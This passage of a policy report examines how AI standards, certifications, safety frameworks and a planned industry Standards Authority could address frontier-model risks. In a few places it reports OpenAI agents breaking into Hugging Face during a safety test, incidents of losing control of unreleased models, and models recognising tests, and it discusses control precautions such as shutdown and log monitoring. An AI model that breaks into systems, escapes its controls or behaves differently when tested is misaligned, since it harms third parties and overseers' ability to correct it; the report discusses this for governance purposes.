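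In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that didn't, and companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored much higher. Selection could explain both differences, since companies already inclined to disclose information are more likely to sign the code and to answer researchers' questions. The index also depends on companies' cooperation, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

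The index measures compliance with the researchers' own criteria, which no standards body has adopted. It doesn't measure outcomes. A company could earn a point for describing its safety tests in detail even if the results were alarming.

### Are model cards complete?

Most developers on Hugging Face are much smaller than the companies in the index. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards there. About 74% of the cards had a completed section on training, but only 2% covered environmental impact. Only 17% covered limitations and 15% evaluation, which a hospital would most want to know about.

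A companion study by Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 8% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or people who publish popular datasets may document them more carefully.

Liang and colleagues tested the first explanation by writing detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with other models. This is one of the few attempts to measure the effect of AI documentation by changing it, but downloads don't measure whether people used the models more safely.

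Counting the cards measures adoption, and counting their completed sections measures, in a limited sense, compliance with a template. Neither study checked whether most of the information was true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which has broadly the same limitation, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. This also measures compliance, although some of the developers may never have claimed to meet the definition.

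### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Crawlers are easier to study because websites record every visit. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that, within about a year, website owners had used robots.txt to close off 5% of all the text in C4, a collection widely used for training, and 28% of the text from its most important sources.

Kim and colleagues at Duke University measured compliance with robots.txt by observing 130 self-identified crawlers on the university's websites for 40 days in 2025. They changed the files during the study to see how the same crawler reacted to different rules. Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules, and some types, including those that fetch pages for AI search, rarely checked the file.

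This experiment is stronger evidence than a survey of company policies because the researchers observed what the crawlers did. But the results cover only one university, and they probably overstate compliance across the web, since operators who intend to ignore the rules have good reason to hide their crawlers' names. The results also don't show what happened to the text, since a developer whose crawler follows robots.txt can still buy the same pages from someone whose crawler ignores it.

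### Counting certificates

A reliable worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find, even though certificates should be the simplest thing to count. ISO's annual survey of certificates for 2024 covered 16 standards. *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification company Global STD, does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among them. It gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, covering 179,877 sites.

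Even in established surveys, a change in counting method can look like a change in adoption. Global STD reports 300,410 ISO 14001 certificates in 2023 and 676,232 in 2024, but certification is unlikely to have more than doubled in a year. The 2024 figures come from a database run by the IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, which had made it mandatory to upload accredited certificates. Earlier surveys relied on certifiers to send in figures voluntarily, and Mesopartner, a consultancy, notes that important certifiers were missing in some years. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the latest edition counts accredited certificates that were valid at the end of 2025. Comparisons of ISO/IEC 42001 totals across years will therefore be reliable only if the method stayed the same, and the totals may leave out certificates from unaccredited certifiers.

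A certificate also gives little information about what its holder does with AI. The Danish software company Auditdata (2026) received one in April for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. Under its terms, the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products. In a worldwide total, it would count the same as a certificate for a company that trains frontier models.

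Certificate counts measure how many organisations have adopted a standard and, because auditors have visited them, to some extent whether they comply with it. They don't measure outcomes, so a count could double whether thousands of firms had improved their risk management or only bought the same set of template documents.

### From a standard to its effects

In the report for NIST on evaluating AI standards, Lane finds no "formal or shared method" for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She proposes starting with a theory of change, an explicit account of how work on a standard is supposed to achieve its goals. Her main example is data integration, which means combining records from different sources.

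Suppose a hospital wants to combine its patient records with those of a laboratory and an insurer. The three organisations identify people differently, so software has to decide whether "M. Lopez, born 1984" and "Maria Lopes, 4 March 1984" are the same person. Two files of 100 rows each require 10,000 comparisons, and two of a million rows require a trillion, so people increasingly use AI for the matching. If it wrongly merges two patients' records, a doctor may read the wrong allergies.

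| Stage | In general | A standard for reporting matching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, research, comments from people affected | Data scientists, hospital staff, studies of matching errors |
| Activities | Drafting and reaching agreement | Choosing which error measures to report and how |
| Outputs | The published standard | A document that hospitals can use |
| Outcomes | Adoption and its first effects | Hospitals report errors in the same way and choose better software |
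| Goals | Innovation, trust, less harm | Fewer patients harmed by mixed-up records |

A standards body controls only the first three stages, which are also the easiest to count. The number of active SC 42 projects, for example, measures activities. The chain can show an evaluator where a standard failed. If hospitals never adopted it, the drafters may have made it too complicated or published it too late. If hospitals adopted it but errors didn't fall, the drafters may have chosen the wrong measures.

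Lane suggests measuring adoption through purchases, downloads, citations and surveys, or by checking whether published documents match what the standard prescribes. Checking documents is the best of these methods, because someone can download a standard and never open it. To measure the standard's effect, an evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. For example, hospitals might have used an older standard instead of none, in which case the new standard's effect is only the improvement over the old one.

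Lane acknowledges that nobody has yet applied this approach to standards. She also writes that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", which assumes what her method is meant to test. Her practical advice is sounder. She recommends that independent outsiders do the evaluation and start collecting data before the standard comes out. No standards body has published NIST's documentation templates as a standard, so a research group still has time to record how a few thousand developers document their models beforehand.

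The final goals could take a very long time to reach. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, although she thinks results may come sooner in AI because the field moves quickly.

### A study that someone could run

A workable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need many companies, which rules out the handful that train frontier models. Hundreds of firms fine-tune existing models and sell them, however, and they will get certified at different times. The study could compare early adopters with similar firms that adopt later:

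1. Before anyone gets certified, researchers recruit firms that plan to do so and record their size, products and customers.
2. Every six months, an independent team gives each firm's latest model the same kinds of hidden test prompts and counts the unacceptable answers.
3. The researchers compare firms that have just been certified with similar firms that have not been yet.
4. They check that the two groups were following similar trends before the first group's certification.

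These firms all want a certificate, so they are probably more alike than adopters and firms that never apply. Firms certified earlier are a poor comparison group because they may still be improving as a result of their own certification, which would make the effect on newer adopters look too small.

Suppose the early group's rate of unacceptable answers falls from 4.0% to 2.6% in the year it is certified, while the rate in the later group, not yet certified, falls from 4.2% to 3.4%. The estimated effect of certification is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 percentage points. If the later group shows a similar extra fall when it is certified, the result is much more convincing.

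A study needs enough firms to distinguish a real effect from chance. If changes vary between firms with a standard deviation of 2 points, a study with 50 firms in each group has a standard error of 0.4 points, so an effect of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 firms in each group, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, and the same effect would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Timing could still mislead the researchers. A firm might hire a good safety team that improves the model and gets the certificate at about the same time. To deal with this, a government could offer free certification to applicants chosen by lottery, then compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose 60% of the winners get certified, compared with 10% of the losers, and the winners' rate of unacceptable answers falls by 0.3 percentage points more. The offer changed the decision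 of half the firms, so the average effect on those firms is about 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 points. Because the difference between the groups is only half as large as before, the study would need about four times as many firms for equally clear results. It would also measure the effect only on firms that get certified because it is free, which may not include the most careless ones.

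## Can consensus standards address the dangers of the most capable models?

If Brindle-70B gives bad medical advice, the hospital can stop using it. But frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, bring dangers that customers can't avoid just by not using them. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and refusing to buy the model wouldn't protect the hospital's patients from that weapon. Frontier models might also help someone attack a power grid's computers, or they might act against their developers' wishes in ways that nobody manages to stop, which researchers call loss of control.

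Some dangers of the most capable models have already appeared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists sophisticated cyberattacks among the threats that frontier AI makes worse. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in 2026.

### Safety frameworks and risk standards

So far, developers have responded mainly with safety frameworks, in which each company describes the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. The first version of the study scored them between 8% and 35%.

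*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford-led memo, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with general risk standards. The standards include ISO 31000, on managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. Both are guidance, so companies can't be certified against them.

Frameworks and standards share the same broad cycle, but the details differ at every step. Somebody takes responsibility, decides which risks are unacceptable, assesses the risks, acts on the results and later reviews the whole process.

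| Step | Typical safety framework | General risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named officer or committee, with little about staff or money | Top management, with enough resources and separate oversight |
| Limits | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, mostly in words | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences |
| Finding risks | A fixed list, such as biological and cyber risks | A broad search, including the limits of what anyone knows |
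| Analysis | Mainly tests of the model, with early signs triggering deeper tests | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of the risk |
| Decision | Specific options, such as halting development | A comparison with the criteria, which managers record and confirm |
| Treatment | Safeguards for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | General principles, a justified plan and a check on the remaining risk |

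The most important difference may be that aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophe, while AI safety frameworks usually don't. Regulators expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Suppose an AI lab sets a threshold of 60% on a set of virology questions and its new model scores 70%. The lab then adds stronger filters, but the score doesn't measure how much likelier an attack has become, so nobody can tell whether the filters are strong enough. Nobody can compare the biological threshold with the one for cyberattacks either.

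Frameworks also tend to leave their definition of risk unstated. OpenAI's refers to "marginal" risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with a search engine and 3 in 1,000 with the model, the model adds 2 in 1,000. But if the lab's baseline includes an equally helpful model that a rival has already released, its own model adds no risk. Every lab could then cite the others' models to justify its own while the total risk kept rising. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make developers state their baseline.

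OpenAI also addresses only risks that meet several conditions, including being measurable. This makes testing easier, but it could exclude a danger precisely because nobody understands it yet.

The general standards have different weaknesses. An organisation applying them starts from the purpose and setting of its system, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Their established techniques, such as tracing a failure back through a tree of possible causes, have had little testing on frontier AI. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the ISO/IEC guide on safety don't explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents, which some developers' frameworks include. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, while a developer can revise its framework at any time, although this also makes it easy to drop inconvenient commitments.

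### INCITS 594202x

An American project could combine the two approaches, as Ziosi and colleagues suggest. INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, will cover the whole cycle of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication, which is not yet known. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part on 16 June.

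The work goes through INCITS, an accredited American standards developer. INCITS/AI, the US counterpart to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has listed Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its participants, alongside the National Security Agency, the State Department and a university. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, publicly backed the new project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, which is an industry body. In July Meserole was due to moderate a discussion of the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

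ANSI gives cyber and biological threats as examples of the risks. Its announcement doesn't mention loss of control, but the committee's chair spoke of "increasingly autonomous" systems, so the committee may well address it. As of early December 2026, no draft appears to be public.

### The June order

The US government has started to look at models itself. On 5 May 2026 it announced that several developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, access to models before release, according to EY. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, after the administration had shelved an earlier draft over worries about innovation.

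Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how the system should work:

1. Agencies develop a secret set of benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the NSA will administer.
2. They decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
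4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
5. The two sides choose those partners together.

All of this is optional, and the order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

Early access gives defenders time to repair weaknesses that the model can find. But the benchmarks concern cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The timing is also better suited to addressing misuse than loss of control. A review that starts 30 days before release could come too late for an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a test.

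### From the Hassabis proposal to a Standards Authority

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It has much more power than a standards body because nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

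On 20 July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices people were already making.

According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a body that government and industry would run together, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI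 standards body* (2026).

Nine days later came The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by early 2027. Its planned work includes:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
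- turning the companies' earlier promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and laboratories

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. 李 notes that the group had not yet contacted everyone on its lists.

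The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December 2026, but they have continued to make promises that it is meant to turn into practices. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, which a British-American foundation drafted.

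### Which of these is a consensus body?

Only the INCITS project clearly passes the US government's tests for a voluntary consensus body.

| | Openness and balance | Due process and appeals | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x | Open to interested parties, with rules against dominance | Yes, under published procedures | Yes |
| June order | No, since agencies run the scheme and the benchmarks are secret | Not designed as a standards process | No |
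| Hassabis proposal | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | FINRA's board adopts rules, subject to government approval |
| Standards Authority | Three competitors are planning it, and membership is unsettled | No published rules | No published rules |

The June order was not meant to create a standards body, so failing the tests doesn't count against it. The Authority is in a more awkward position because it would copy FINRA's private control without FINRA's compulsory membership or government supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

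### Ten doublings in three years

METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported on 20 November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The effect on a slow committee is easy to calculate:

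Growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick industry specification | 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| NIST's documentation draft, from launch to close of comments | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| An ISO/IEC project that uses its basic time limit | 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times |

METR estimated that the best public models could do software tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. After ten more doublings, they could do tasks that take a person almost 14 years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and software tasks are an imperfect guide to the ability to make a weapon. But even at half the speed, the length of the tasks models can do would grow 32-fold while the committee worked. In ANSI (2026), Mohsen Seifi of the standards body ASTM described AI as "advancing faster than the standards infrastructure" that its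 safe use requires.

One remedy is to publish faster. The Frontier Model Forum has released a framework on jailbreaks, is taking public comments until 21 December 2026, and plans to update the framework as people discover new jailbreaks. An international committee could hardly start a project in that time. However, the Forum's members are the developers themselves, and the Forum will consult them when deciding which comments to accept.

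Another response to the speed objection is to standardise rules that stay useful as models improve. A maximum score on a particular hacking test might be useless within a year, but a rule that developers must repeat their tests whenever a model is notably more capable than the last one they tested would still make sense after models had improved many times over. INCITS 594202x is also a national project, so it doesn't have to wait for dozens of countries to vote. The speed objection therefore applies strongly to fixed tests and limits, but much less to rules about when to test, who decides and what to report.

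### No agreed measure of alignment

Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. There is no accepted way to measure it, so it is hard to write a requirement that an assessor could verify.

Showing that a dangerous failure is very rare through testing alone would take an enormous number of trials. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that an agent tries to escape its controls in fewer than one in a million tasks, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials. At a rate of one in a million, there could still be 100 escape attempts a day on a service that handles 100 million tasks daily. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same in both, but leading models can often recognise a test.

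Aircraft engineers show that a design is safe by combining the known failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developers can't do the same calculation.

Standards can still cover the precautions around a model whose alignment is uncertain. An assessor can verify that an agent has no access to the open internet, that staff can shut it down within a stated time, that somebody reads its logs, and that the developer wrote down in advance which results would make it stop training. Dangerous knowledge is also easier to test than alignment, because an evaluator can count how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes. However, customers and politicians may take a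 certificate for good precautions as proof that the model is aligned.

Government AI safety institutes could help with the science, since they employ researchers who test frontier models. CAISI's tasks include evaluating American and foreign systems, as NIST describes, and it already sees some models before the public does. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three groupings through which such institutes could work:

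| Countries involved | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with other signatories | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

The groupings can operate at the same time. A small group can share sensitive test results, but its thresholds won't bind developers elsewhere. An agreement with China on incident response would cover many more of the leading developers, and neither country would have to reveal how it tests models for weapons knowledge.

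### Developers writing their own rules

The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them, and those companies lose money when a rule delays a release. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, is a discouraging example of what can follow. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*. He sees a narrow role for self-regulators, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, both criticised self-regulation of AI in September.

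Supporters can reply that outsiders will take part. Outsiders can join the INCITS committee and appeal against its decisions, but in the Standards Authority they may have only the posts that the companies choose to give them. A respected scientist without a vote could lend credibility to rules she would have rejected. The Authority could also follow FINRA in having more board members from outside the industry than from within it.

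Companies also have some reason to want strict rules if their rivals face them too. A lab that delays a release by a month for extra tests gives its competitors a month's lead. If all of them accept the same delay, nobody falls behind. But antitrust law exists in part to prevent competitors from agreeing to release products later.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing to do so, so the plaintiffs will need evidence beyond similar public statements.

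A joint standards body creates a different problem because it exists to reach agreements. The 2004 statute that protects standards bodies from automatic antitrust liability covers only those with the five attributes of a consensus body. INCITS has a good claim to that protection, but the Standards Authority would not if three companies kept control of it. The statute also excludes participating companies from its definition of a standards body, so it wouldn't protect the members of even a well-designed Authority.

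They could still defend their rules as reasonable. A common format for reporting incidents would be easy to justify because it barely restricts competition. A shared limit on how fast anyone may train larger models would be much harder to justify, even though it might do more for safety. The Authority could therefore favour paperwork over rules that would slow a dangerous project, for fear of lawsuits.

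Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The companies could at least learn from such guidance which kinds of testing and information-sharing the government doesn't intend to challenge.

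### When a company declines

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the new body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 reports that the Authority's first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the Authority might assess them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry instead that the Authority will shut smaller and open developers out of writing the rules.

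How much one developer not adopting a standard matters depends on the danger. In a hypothetical example, five developers each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model, and a standard cuts that chance by 90%.

| Developers following the standard | Chance of at least one loss of control in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Four of five | 1.4% |
| All five | 0.5% |

When one company refuses to adopt a standard, it accounts for most of the remaining risk of accidents, but the standard still prevents many accidents at the other companies. The standard does less against misuse, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If four companies block questions about pathogens and the fifth doesn't, the attacker will use the fifth company's model. Wide adoption therefore matters more for preventing biological and cyber misuse than for preventing accidents inside each laboratory,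 and open weights make it even harder to achieve.

A voluntary standard can come to cover more companies over time. Customers and insurers may demand evidence that a company meets it, and the Appia Foundation hopes to make such evidence easier to check. A legislature can also refer to the standard in law, and having a tested text ready could save years. But the companies drafting a standard know that it could gain legal force, which gives them another reason to keep the requirements light.

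### The case for mandatory standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. ARI (2026) made this request in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, joined by allies including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. The groups also want compulsory independent audits and federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

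They argue that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. In their view, voluntary transparency shows outsiders only what each company chooses to reveal. An inspector with legal powers could examine models inside the laboratory, even at a company that had refused to join any voluntary scheme.

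That answers the objections about incentives and coverage better than any of the voluntary schemes. But it doesn't provide a way to measure alignment, and a law that required proof of alignment now would either stop frontier development or lead regulators to accept poor evidence. Some supporters of ARI's position might welcome a stop to frontier development. Governments are also not always quick, as the EU's delays show, and American law would have limited reach over a foreign model that anyone can download.

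Congress could decide which companies must submit to inspection, which incidents they must report and when they have to stop, and leave a consensus body to specify the test procedures and report formats. Developers would still help write the technical parts, but they wouldn't decide how much risk everyone else has to accept. INCITS 594202x could supply some of the text for such a law if its committee writes requirements an inspector can verify rather than general advice.
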